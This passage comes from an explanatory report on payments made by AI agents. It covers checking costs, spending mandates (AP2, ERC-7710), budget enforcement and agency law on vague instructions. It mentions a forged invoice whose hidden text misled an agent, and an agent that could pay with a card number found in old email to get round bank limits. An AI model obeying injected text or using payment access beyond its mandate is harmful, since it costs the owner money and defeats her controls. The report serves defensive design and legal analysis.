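| 5% (coding test, after 50 or more prompts) | £680 |

The £840 invoice is worth checking in every row, but this depends on the error rate, which nobody knows for real payments. If only 0.05% of payments are wrong, every figure in the table rises tenfold, and the invoice is worth checking only if the owner catches at least 40% of errors. So even quite inattentive checking can be worthwhile for large payments.

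The loss in the formula is what remains after any refund, so a single threshold for all payments makes little sense. If cardholders recovered three-quarters of a wrong payment on average (another invented figure), the £68 threshold would rise to £272 for card payments. It would stay at £68 on a blockchain, where Algithami equates a mistaken transaction with permanent loss.

Refunds also make a check worth less to the owner than to her and the banks together. If her bank would reimburse all but £100 of the £840, and she catches one error in ten, a check saves her 5p on average but costs her 17p, so she has no financial reason to do it. Including the banks' losses, the same check saves 42p, more than it costs. A legislator could use this to defend compulsory confirmation, although requiring her to confirm a payment wouldn't ensure that she read the details.

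#### Asking less often

In the model, d is fixed, but it probably falls with every unnecessary prompt. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the firm makes 500 payments a year of £840 each. Fifty of them are unusual in some way, such as having new bank details. Of the 2.5 wrong payments expected in a year, two are among those fifty.

If the owner has to approve all 500 payments and catches 10% of the errors, she stops one wrong payment every four years, and the checks cost her about £85 a year. If she sees only the fifty unusual payments and catches half of the errors among them, she stops one wrong payment a year, and the checks cost £8.50 a year. She misses every error among the other 450, but checking those at the 10% rate she manages when tired would save her money only if each error lost her more than about £1,530.

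With so few prompts, she also has time for a better check, such as calling the supplier on a number she already had. A five-minute call costs about £1.67 of her time. If it exposes 95% of wrong account numbers, it saves an average of almost £32 per unusual payment. Few people would make 500 such calls a year, but 50 would take only a little over four hours.

The result depends on the software choosing the right fifty payments. If the errors were spread evenly over all 500, an owner who checked fifty at random with the same care would stop only one error every eight years. *AESP* aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions automatically while stopping or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones, which would be about 25 a year for this firm. This is a hypothesis that its author has not yet tested. A fraudster who learns the rules can also try to make a payment look ordinary.

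Banks and agent providers could measure d for payments instead of guessing it. Airport scanners insert false images of weapons into real baggage scans to keep staff alert and to measure how many they miss. A payment app could occasionally show its user an invoice with a wrong account number, in a prompt that can't move any money, and tell her afterwards whether she caught it. If she kept approving the false invoices, the app could send her fewer prompts and have somebody else confirm unusual payments.

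## Writing an agent's authority so that software can enforce it

The small firm's owner could tell an employee to "pay routine invoices below £1,000", because the employee knows the suppliers and can ask questions. A bank's computer can only compare the values in a payment instruction with stored values, so somebody has to turn the owner's wishes into numbers, lists and dates.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a general version of this idea. It would extend the login standards that websites already use so that an agent carries a credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. Payment companies have since developed more specific formats.

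### What a mandate has to state

In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues list most of the terms that a record of an agent's authority needs. They work for ChainIT, which sells a system for keeping such records, but the list is sensible. The table applies those terms and a few others to the firm's invoices.

| Dimension | Example | Can software check it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
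| Amount per payment | At most £1,000 | Yes |
| Total per period | At most £8,000 in 30 days | Yes, with one shared running total |
| Payee | Listed suppliers | Yes for account numbers, less reliably for names |
| Purpose | Routine invoices | No, unless the owner replaces it with codes or order numbers |
| Asset | Pounds from the business account | Yes |
| Time | Expires after 30 days | Yes, if the check happens when the money moves |
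| Number of uses | At most 20 payments | Yes, with a shared count |
| Right to delegate further | None | Partly |
| Revocation | The owner can cancel at any time | Yes, if the program looks up the current status |
| Calling in a person | Ask about any new payee | Yes for "new payee", no for "anything suspicious" |

Purpose is the hardest part of an agent's authority to write down. AP2, the agent payments protocol, lets a user replace it with product codes. In one example from its documentation, the agent must buy one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with both pairs of shoes or no socks fails the check. The check is exact only because somebody has already picked the products, and software cannot determine whether an invoice is "routine" by comparing values.

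Software can only partly check whether an agent has delegated its authority, because it can verify which key signed a payment but not who told the agent to sign it. An agent that is not allowed to delegate could still sign payments on another agent's instructions.

Whether a revocation stops a payment depends on how recently the program checked the mandate's status. Blackburn and colleagues would accept a stored copy of that status for low-risk payments but require a live check for risky ones. If the program relied on an hour-old copy, the agent could keep spending for up to an hour after the owner cancelled.

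Limits can also interact in ways the owner didn't intend. If she allows £1,000 a month *per supplier* and lists eight suppliers, the agent can spend £8,000 a month. Adding a ninth supplier raises that to £9,000, even though she hasn't changed any amount. The payments company Dakota deals with this by blocking new payees unless the rule also has an overall ceiling. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

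### The small firm's mandate

Suppose the owner signs a mandate with four terms, and her bank enforces it:

- each payment is at most £1,000;
- all payments together are at most £8,000 a month;
- the money goes only to account numbers on her supplier list;
- the mandate expires after 30 days.

"A month" needs a definition before a program can use it. If the £8,000 limit resets on the first day of each calendar month and the mandate starts on the 15th, the agent could spend £8,000 before the reset and another £8,000 after it, all within 30 days. Here, the limit covers the mandate's whole 30 days.

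| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £840 to a listed supplier's account | Paid | Within every limit |
| £1,050 to a listed supplier's account | Refused | Above £1,000 |
| Eight payments of £999 to listed accounts | Paid | The total is £7,992 |
| A ninth payment of £999 | Refused | The total would be £8,991 |
| £840 to new bank details on a forged invoice | Refused | The account isn't on the list |
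| A duplicate invoice from a listed supplier | Paid | No term in the mandate covers duplicates |
| £840 on day 31 | Refused | The mandate has expired |

All nine payments of £999 pass the £1,000 test, so only the monthly limit stops the last one. After the eighth payment the agent has £8 left, and the bank would refuse to pay even a genuine £50 invoice until the owner intervened.

The bank refuses to pay the forged invoice without having to detect the forgery or the hidden text that misled the agent. The same check blocks payment to an invented account number, unless that number belongs to another supplier on the list.

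The duplicate invoice is harder to block. The owner could forbid two payments with the same supplier and invoice number, which would catch an exact copy but not a second invoice for the same work under a new number. She could forbid two payments of the same amount to the same supplier within 30 days, but the bank might also refuse a genuine weekly delivery charge. Her limits would also all allow an inflated invoice from a listed supplier, such as £900 for £700 worth of flour.

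So the most the firm can lose under this mandate is £8,000, and the money would go to suppliers it knows and can ask for a refund. If she renewed the mandate every 30 days without checking the payments, the maximum loss would be about £97,000 a year.

### Payments that run at the same time

The bank can block the ninth payment only if it has counted the other eight. Suppose the firm has spent £7,000 of its £8,000 limit when two invoices for £800 arrive together. If software handles them in parallel, each check may show £1,000 left, and both payments may go out, bringing the total to £8,600.

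*Token Budgets* includes an experiment on this problem that involved spending on AI models rather than payments. Three tasks ran in parallel, each spending 23 units against a shared cap of 60. All three passed the check before any had spent anything, so the total reached 69 in all 30 runs. When the tasks had to check one at a time and reserve their estimated cost before starting, none of another 30 runs exceeded the cap.

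A reservation works like a hotel's hold on a guest's card. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) sets out the conditions under which it keeps total spending within a budget. In slightly simplified form, for each payment *j*,

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j

Here r_j is the amount the software reserves, u_j is the limit written into the payment instruction, and a_j is what the seller charges. If the reservations add up to no more than the budget, the total charges can't exceed it either. The software has to record each reservation before it issues the instruction, or another payment could use the same money in between.

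The software cannot enforce the condition a_j ≤ u_j, because the firm that makes the charge has to respect the limit. If the firm may exceed the limit by some tolerance, the software must reserve the limit plus that tolerance. For a £500 hotel booking with a 10% tolerance, it would reserve £550.

When to release a reservation is less obvious. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a $500 trip in which one task has claimed a $300 allowance. If the user cancels the task, the $300 stays reserved, because the agent may already have spent it or started a payment. An allowance that no task has claimed becomes available again. This is safe, but *TrustBound* doesn't implement automatic recovery of claimed money, so a task that spent nothing could still leave $300 unusable.

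Delegating to another agent raises the same counting problem. *Concordat* (2026) is a programming tool for AI agents. When an agent hands work to a helper, the software subtracts the helper's share from the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same allowance. The program enforcing a limit can have bugs too. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper "minus £50" would have raised the first agent's budget by £50. The developers fixed this in the next version.

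### AP2 when nobody is present

Google created AP2 and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Version 0.2 was current in late November 2026.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each begins as an *open* mandate, which contains limits, and leads to a *closed* mandate, which covers one specific purchase. If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she isn't, the process in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* runs as follows:

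1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the user's request.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model, shows both to the user. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Both name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
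4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, and sometimes the card network, checks the closed payment mandate against the limits in the open one. If it complies, the agent receives a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the closed checkout mandate against the open one and starts the payment.
7. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

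In the documentation's sample data, a user gives her agent an hour to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200, and the agent finds them for $199. Each closed mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the open mandate and of the checkout, so a thief who copied the closed mandate couldn't use it for a different purchase. The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment firms, not the shop. Withholding the limit from the shop helps with the problem described earlier of agents telling sellers their budgets, though an agent could still mention the figure.

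AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and have other parties check its work with ordinary code. Dividing the checks between parties matters because the merchant profits from the sale. A dishonest merchant could ignore the list of permitted items, but the credential provider separately checks the amount and the payee.

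The process still depends on the owner and her agent provider. The agent drafts the open mandate, so if it misunderstands her, she has to notice the mistake on the screen, though she only has to check once per mandate. In one version of AP2, the agent provider signs the mandate with its own key instead of one tied to her. Merchants and payment firms then have to trust the provider's claim that she agreed.

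#### Writing the firm's mandate in AP2

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a field for nearly every term the small firm needs: a range for each payment, a total budget, a list of payees, a range of dates, and a maximum number of uses. But the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on each payment in minor units, such as pence, so £1,000 should appear as 100000. The short example beside that definition instead gives a maximum of 100.50. The documentation doesn't specify a unit for the budget. If the owner wrote 8000 to mean £8,000 and a program read it as pence, the agent would stop at £80. If the owner's software wrote 800000 and the bank's software read it as pounds, the limit would be £800,000.

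AP2's payee list also doesn't meet the firm's needs, because it identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but not by a bank account. Somebody has to match the supplier's ID to the right account, and the fraudster in the invoice case attacks that step. A supplier that used AP2 would sign its own checkout, which a fraudster couldn't do without the supplier's key. But this firm's suppliers email their invoices, and AP2's first version supports card payments, with instant bank transfers planned for later. For now, a list of account numbers kept at the bank would suit the firm better.

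Enforcing a budget requires a running total, which a signed document can't keep by itself. AP2 requires software to add each approved amount to the total, but not every product does so. FARIGATE, a small vendor's tool for checking agents' payments, records AP2's budget and recurrence limits but doesn't yet enforce them. An owner who saw "£8,000" on her approval screen would have no way of knowing that the limit wasn't enforced.

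AP2 also has to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases at once. It relies mainly on the ordinary code around the agent, which must wait for a signed rejection before trying again. Payment firms may reject overlapping requests but don't have to. Requiring them to do so would better protect against a hijacked agent. A security analysis of AP2, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), lists 48 threats, nine of which concern failures to keep transaction records consistent from one stage to the next.

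Developers can add new types of limit, such as a ban on repeated invoice numbers. A program that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can then send the purchase back to the user for approval. This is the right default, but she would often have to approve purchases herself until enough companies supported a useful new limit. Rules that cover a group of payments need more work. *ActWithin* (2026) points out that somebody would have to define such a rule outside AP2 and decide who enforces it. The current list of permitted items also can't be divided among several checkouts, so an agent buying the shoes in one shop and the socks in another would need two mandates.

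### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has also contributed it to the FIDO Alliance. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines and communicates a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent proves that consent to others. Verifiable Intent can work with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

A Verifiable Intent credential links the user to a cryptographic key, often one that her phone or computer protects. It lists the limits she approved, and different companies can see different parts of it. For example, the shop might see the permitted goods while the card issuer sees the spending limit. Each company can check the signature itself instead of asking the agent provider for its logs.

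This could make disputes much easier to settle. If the owner approved £1,000 per invoice and her agent paid £1,400, the card issuer could see at once that the payment exceeded her limit. It would help less with the £840 invoice, because a signature proves which limits she approved but not which invoices she would have considered genuine.

FIDO's working groups are now turning both contributions into standards. Kaushik's main argument for standards is that companies will otherwise describe consent and limits in incompatible ways. The alliance has an interest in promoting standards, but the confusion over units in AP2 suggests he is right, because even one format can be read in different ways and a dozen formats would make the problem worse.

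### Delegation on a blockchain

A *smart account* is a wallet that is itself a program with spending rules. A newer Ethereum feature, EIP-7702, lets the owner of an ordinary account add such a program to it.

The owner can then give her agent a *session key*, a separate key with limited powers. The account might accept payments signed with this key for 30 days, up to £8,000 in total, and only to certain addresses. If a thief steals the session key, he gets only those powers. The owner keeps the main key elsewhere and can cancel the session key, although the agent can keep spending until the network processes the cancellation.

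ERC-7710, a draft Ethereum standard, provides a common way to delegate such powers. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The owner of an account signs a delegation that lets another party act through the account, subject to "caveats". Each caveat is a small program that runs before and after an action and can block it. Existing caveats can restrict the total amount, the amount per period, the recipient, the time and the number of uses.

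A delegation under ERC-7710 starts with full power over the account, and each caveat restricts that power. If a caveat is forgotten, whatever it would have restricted stays unlimited. According to You and colleagues, a delegation for agent payments needs at least a maximum amount, a fixed recipient who can receive only plain transfers, and a time limit.

Blockchains handle running totals well. The caveat programs store how much the agent has spent, and the network processes transactions in a single order, so two payments can't both use the last £1,000. The main weakness is that a blockchain can check only what is recorded on it. It can compare an address with a list, but it can't verify that the address belongs to the supplier or that the flour arrived.

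### A valid signature that grants too much

You et al., at the University of Notre Dame, studied what can go wrong between a mandate and the wallet that carries it out. A mandate might name a shop and an amount in dollars, but the wallet signs an instruction whose effect depends on programs on the blockchain. The mandate and the instruction can both look correct while the signature allows far more than the buyer approved.

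In their example, a buyer tells her agent to pay a coffee company at most 25 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, by Friday. The agent asks her wallet to sign a permission that shows the right company, amount, token and date. But Friday is only the deadline for submitting the permission. Once the company submits it, the permission to spend never expires, and whoever controls the company's key, including a thief who steals it a month later, can send the 25 USDC to anyone.

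The paper's solution is to compare the mandate with all the transfers that somebody could make with the signed object, instead of with the details on the screen. The paper calls this set of transfers the object's "authority closure". If *M* is the set of transfers the buyer allowed, a signature is safe only if the authority closure is contained in *M*. For the kinds of instruction it studies, the paper proves that an instruction granting spending power can meet this test only if it fixes the recipient, caps the total and keeps every transfer within the permitted time. Some common types of permission let the spender choose the recipient, so they can never meet the test, whatever amounts and dates the buyer enters.

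They then generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds and ran 62,979 programs that tried to misuse them. For 1,680 of the objects, at least one program made a transfer outside the mandate. They counted how many of these unsafe objects various checks would have missed.

| Check | Unsafe objects accepted, of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the expected payment | 840 |
| Simulate it and look for leftover spending permissions | 630 |
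| Compare the payee, amount, asset and blockchain | 570 |
| Compare those and the expiry date | 295 |
| Allow only approved addresses, with amount limits | 646 |
| The authors' checker, Closure | 0 |

Combining checks doesn't solve the problem, because 265 unsafe objects passed both the comparison that includes expiry and the list of approved addresses. One was a permission for 285.09 USDC, which a test program used to take the money 30 days after the mandate had expired.

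Simulation does badly because it tries only the expected payment. Signing a permission moves no money at first, so the simulation finds nothing wrong. The usual check in x402, the standard for payments by software, compares the payment with the merchant's requirements, which don't show what the buyer approved. It accepted 120 of the 780 unsafe objects it applied to when the merchant stated its requirements honestly, and 690 when the merchant could write whatever it liked.

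Closure also accepted all 450 safe objects. The same people wrote the checker, the test cases and most of the attacks, so the perfect score deserves some suspicion. The researchers recognised this and also used a separate tool that generates its own sequences of actions. It found violations in 49 of the 56 unsafe objects it tried and none in the safe ones. They also added Closure to a real x402 client in a local test. Closure allowed a 25 USDC purchase but refused to sign for a different payee or for 26 USDC, although the client's own limit was 40 USDC.

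The researchers made all the objects themselves, so the results don't show how often real agents sign such things. Closure relies on a list of blockchain programs with known behaviour and refuses anything else, so an outdated list would block some legitimate payments. It also needs the mandate in blockchain terms. Somebody has to translate "Bean & Byte, $25" into an address and an amount of a particular token, and a mistake there would make every later check compare the payment with the wrong thing. You et al. want payment protocols to include these details and to tie each closed mandate to the exact object the wallet signs.

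### Where the limits are enforced

The same £1,000 limit can be strong or weak depending on which program applies it.

| Where the limit is enforced | Could the agent get around it? |
|---|---|
| In the model's instructions | Yes, by misreading or ignoring them |
| In the agent provider's ordinary code | Not through the model alone, but the owner depends on the provider to run the code properly |
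| At the merchant, as with AP2's checkout mandate | Not by itself, but a dishonest merchant could skip the check |
| At the credential provider or card network | Not when paying with that credential |
| At the bank | Not when paying from that account with the limited access |
| In a smart account | Not with a properly limited session key, but yes with the main key |

The bank is the best place to enforce limits on the firm's invoice payments because it holds the account numbers, keeps the running total and gains nothing from an extra sale. But it can't check the contents of a shopping agent's basket, so AP2's split between the merchant and the payment firms makes more sense for shopping. A smart account depends least on any company's good behaviour, but it also leaves the owner the least room for error in writing caveats.

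Each of these limits covers only one way of paying. The bank can limit the agent to £8,000 a month from the business account, but the agent also reads the firm's email. If an old message contains the firm's card number, the agent may be able to pay with that instead, and the bank's mandate won't apply.

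## What an agent may do when its instructions are vague

Even a mandate that software can enforce leaves out much of what its author wants. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and check her bags in again. A payee list or a price limit would not stop the purchase, because the airline is real and the price is acceptable.

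In a slightly harsher version, a traveller in London asks her agent for a flight to Denver on 12 March, with at most one stop, for under £700. The agent buys two separate tickets, one to Chicago for £350 and one from Chicago to Denver for £250, with an hour between them. She notices this a week later. Neither ticket is refundable, and because they are separate, the second airline owes her nothing if she misses its flight. She keeps the first ticket, buys a later flight from Chicago to Denver, and loses the £250 spent on the original second ticket.

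She never said that she had to be able to make the connection, and she wouldn't have thought to say it to a human travel agent either. Courts have long had ways to fill such gaps in a human agent's instructions, but only some of those methods work for software.

### How the law fills gaps for human agents

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. English agency law is broadly similar. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw. The Restatement's rules for agents therefore apply to an AI agent only by analogy, though they can apply to the company that supplies it.

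#### Actual authority

Actual authority comes from what the principal communicates to the agent. It is *express* if she tells him to book the 9.40 to Chicago, and *implied* for whatever the task requires, such as paying the airport tax. Both depend on what the agent reasonably believes she wants, given her words and what he knows about her. If an assistant knows that his boss refuses to fly overnight, he has no authority to book a night flight, even if she forgot to mention it this time.

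A court can't easily determine what a language model believed, but most of this test still applies because the court can ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood from the same instruction and information. It is harder to decide what counts as the same information. An agent with access to ten years of email could find a 2019 message in which the traveller complained about a short connection. Nobody would expect a human assistant to have read that message, but software can search the whole inbox in seconds.

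#### Apparent authority

Apparent authority, which can already bind cardholders, protects outsiders who reasonably rely on how the principal has behaved. For example, a firm that appoints a purchasing manager can't back out of orders he places with suppliers by revealing a secret £500 limit.

The doctrine of apparent authority carries over fairly well to AI agents, because it depends on what the principal did and what the merchant could reasonably believe, and hardly at all on the agent. Machine-readable mandates could change what a merchant can reasonably believe. A merchant that can read a £1,000 limit cannot reasonably rely on the agent's authority to spend £1,400. If the protocol hides the limit from the merchant, as AP2 does, the merchant can still rely on apparent authority, and the principal has to count on the payment firm to refuse the charge.

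#### Ratification

A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. If the boss learns that her assistant bought the wrong flight and takes it anyway, she has ratified the purchase. She normally has to know the important facts for the ratification to count, and she can't ratify only the parts of a deal she likes.

The doctrine is technically hard to apply to software because it covers people who act, or claim to act, on someone's behalf, and a tool does neither. A court could probably reach the same result by holding that the user accepted the goods. Silence is a bigger practical problem, because a user who gets 40 purchase notices a week and reads none of them may seem to have accepted all 40 purchases. The knowledge requirement should protect her, but she would have to persuade a court that she never read the notices.

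#### The duty to ask

In *Ireland v Livingston*, an English case of 1872, a buyer ordered 500 tons of sugar from Mauritius and added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter. His agents could get only about 400 tons and shipped those. The House of Lords held that he had to accept the sugar because the order was ambiguous and the agents had read it reasonably. Writing to England to ask what he meant would have taken weeks. In a 1983 case, the Court of Appeal in London pointed out that modern communications make it easier to ask, so an agent who sees the ambiguity may have to seek clarification. The Restatement also bases an agent's authority on a reasonable reading of the instructions, and a guess is hard to defend as reasonable if a quick question would have settled the matter.

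An AI agent can ask questions at any hour for almost no money, so the main drawback is the time the user spends answering. If an answer takes 17p worth of her time, like the 30-second check earlier, a question about the £250 ticket is worth asking when the chance that it will save the money is above about one in 1,500. For a £3 sandwich, the chance would have to be above about one in 18. On these figures, the agent should ask about almost any doubt over an expensive ticket but hardly ever about a sandwich. It also has to notice the doubt in the first place, and it won't ask about customs if it never considers them.

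Human agents owe their principals care and obedience. An agent who exceeds his authority can be liable to his principal for the loss, and often to the merchant too, because he implicitly promised that he had authority. Software owes no duties and has no money to pay damages. So the rules that bind the traveller to the airlines apply reasonably well to software agents, but she has no one to sue for an agent's carelessness unless a court or a contract makes the agent provider liable in its place.

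### Rules written for automated contracts

Statutes on electronic contracts mostly address the earlier question of whether a contract exists at all if no person looked at it. The main American model is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

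Under section 14 of UETA, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under section 9, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as her own. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that such programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". The traveller's contracts with the two airlines would therefore almost certainly be valid.

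*Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithmic agent may not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. If courts accepted this, a seller such as an airline would bear the loss, although it never saw the instructions, and users would gain from being vague. In contract law, courts generally judge agreement by what each side outwardly showed the other, and an airline that receives an order and a payment has seen a clear acceptance. Scholz's objection is stronger against the agent provider, which received the instructions and could have asked what they meant.

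#### A rule for the wrong kind of error

Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo some mistaken orders. Suppose she types 1,000 boxes instead of 100 on a shop's automated order page. She can undo the order if the page gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she tells the shop promptly, she follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and she hasn't benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right by contract, but it can keep the rule from applying by adding a confirmation screen.

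The rule covers only mistakes an individual makes herself when dealing with someone else's program. If her own agent turns 100 into 1,000, under the comments this is a system error, and the general law of mistake applies unless the parties agreed on a way to detect errors. She therefore has more protection when she makes the mistake herself than when her software does.

As with bank payments under Article 4A, a business could agree on such a procedure with its regular suppliers. An American firm and its supplier might agree that, for any order above twice the usual quantity, the supplier will send a code that the firm's system must return before the goods ship. If the supplier ships 1,000 boxes without sending the code, and the check would have caught the error, the firm can avoid the order. This works only if the parties agreed on the procedure beforehand, which the traveller and the airlines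 had not done.

#### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another method. That person can't deny that the action was theirs just because the result was unexpected. To identify the user, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The traveller would therefore count as the user, even though a company runs the agent for her.

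Article 8 softens this, but countries can leave it out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

Suppose the small firm's agent orders 1,000 boxes of printer paper from a shop that has delivered ten a month for years. The firm could hardly have expected this, and the shop should probably have realised that something was wrong. Article 8 would stop the shop from enforcing the order. The traveller would lose against the Denver airline, because it had no reason to find one passenger's ticket surprising. The guide applies the article to third-party interference as well as to a program's own errors, so it could also cover an order caused by hidden text, but only if the seller should have noticed the problem.

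The model law does not cover a user's claim against the company that runs the system for her, which is the most important claim in the flight case.

#### European rules for digital assistants

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legislators, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. Under the project's guiding principles, the assistant's actions count as the consumer's own, she keeps her normal consumer rights, and she should be able to set the parameters the assistant uses to choose. The last principle could prevent some disputes, because a booking assistant that displayed "minimum connection: 1 hour" would prompt the traveller to change it.

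The small firm isn't a consumer, so it would need something else, such as the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting for businesses to put into their own agreements. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not approved the May 2026 version.

### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading case on what happens when programs trade with each other by mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The number of offers on the exchange gradually fell.

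On 19 April, software at the exchange Quoine calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, offered by a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

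Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two customers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it. The court rejected this argument by four to one. The majority held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts, and that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge.

To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority considered the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed its program. They asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, actually or constructively, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Anything he or B2C2 learned between then and the trades would also have counted, but they had learned nothing relevant.

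Judge Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening. The next morning, Boonen sent an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and would have let the reversal stand.

The majority's approach gives traders certainty, and they could have bargained for a right to review trades. But the approach can reward programmers for giving little thought to strange events. Mance's test fits the facts better, because nobody who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have taken it for a normal trade. But it would also open more automated trades to challenge.

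### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority limited its reasoning to *deterministic* programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what somebody programmed them to do. With such a program, a court can trace the strange price back to the person who chose it, in this case Boonen, who typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why.

Suppose an airline mistakenly lists a £500 seat for £5 and an AI agent buys it. The model's developer never considered this airline, the agent provider only told the model to find good fares, and the traveller was asleep. Asking what the programmer knew doesn't help, because nobody decided in advance what the agent should do about a £5 seat.

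Turning off the randomness in a language model wouldn't solve this. The model might then give the same answer every time, as B2C2's program did, but it would still be an answer that nobody chose.

The agent's log might even contain the words "this looks like a pricing error, so book quickly". If a human agent had thought this, the law would usually treat the traveller as knowing it too. If the model is only a tool, the airline may be unable to show that anybody knew of the error, despite the log. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on a user's state of mind but left the question to judges.

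Part of the majority's approach still applies if the traveller learns that her agent keeps finding mispriced seats and lets it continue so that she can profit, because a court can then look at what she knew. In other cases, Mance's test seems better suited to language models, since a court can ask what a reasonable buyer would have thought of a £5 seat without having to find someone who programmed the purchase.

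### The one-hour connection under four standards

*Quoine* concerned whether the trades were binding, and nobody in it was suing the maker of an AI agent for misreading an instruction. In the flight case, the traveller might have a claim against the agent provider, an airline or neither. If the provider is liable for the agent's actions as a human agent would be for his own, who bears the £250 depends on how a court reads the traveller's instruction.

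| Standard | Result for the booking | Who bears the £250 |
|---|---|---|
| The literal words | Authorised, since the date, price and number of stops all comply | The traveller |
| What a reasonable agent would infer | Not authorised, since a ticket has to be usable | The provider |
| What this user would have wanted | Depends on her luggage, habits and past bookings | The provider if it had signs that she would object, otherwise the traveller |
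| What the merchant could see | Binding, since the Denver airline saw an ordinary order | The traveller, unless she can recover from the provider |

The literal standard is the easiest to apply, and software can apply it before the purchase. But the traveller would have to think of every way a flight can be useless. The standard can also favour her unreasonably. If she asked to arrive by 6 p.m. and the agent booked a much cheaper flight landing at 6.02, she could reject a booking that most people would be glad to have.

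To apply the reasonable-agent standard, a court must choose whom to compare the AI agent with. A professional travel agent knows that passengers entering the United States collect their bags at the first airport, while a friend booking the trip as a favour might not. A provider that advertises its product as a travel agent has little ground to object if a court compares the product with a professional. The standard could also rise over time, because a mistake that every agent makes this year may look careless once most have stopped making it.

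A standard based on what this particular user wanted comes closest to her real interests. A traveller with one small rucksack and fast-track entry to the United States might be happy with a one-hour connection in Chicago. But this standard is the hardest to apply honestly, because after a missed flight almost anyone will say she would never have accepted the connection. A court would have to rely on what the agent could have known when it booked, such as a request for ski storage in Denver. Providers would need to collect a lot of personal information to meet this standard.

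The merchant standard would give a different result if one website had sold both tickets. That site could see the gap between the flights, so article 8 might prevent it from keeping the money if it should have realised that no traveller would expect such a plan. Merchants can also change the outcome by contract. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk of disputed authority to the agent platform, while small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power to do so.

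These standards can work together because the first three concern the traveller and the provider, and the last concerns the merchant. The Denver airline could keep its £250 because it did nothing wrong, and the provider could repay the traveller because a competent agent would have avoided the booking or asked her first. The law treats human agents in roughly this way, and the loss falls on the company best able to make the software allow for customs queues.

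Providers can reduce the uncertainty, as Goodwin recommends, by stating how much discretion the agent has over points the user didn't mention. They could also require her to approve the terms of each purchase, which would be safer but, Goodwin concedes, would make the product less attractive. Visa requires providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what she delegated, and keep records. Following these rules probably protects a provider from Visa's fines but not from its customers' claims. The records would help a court decide what the agent should have known.

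### A test in two stages

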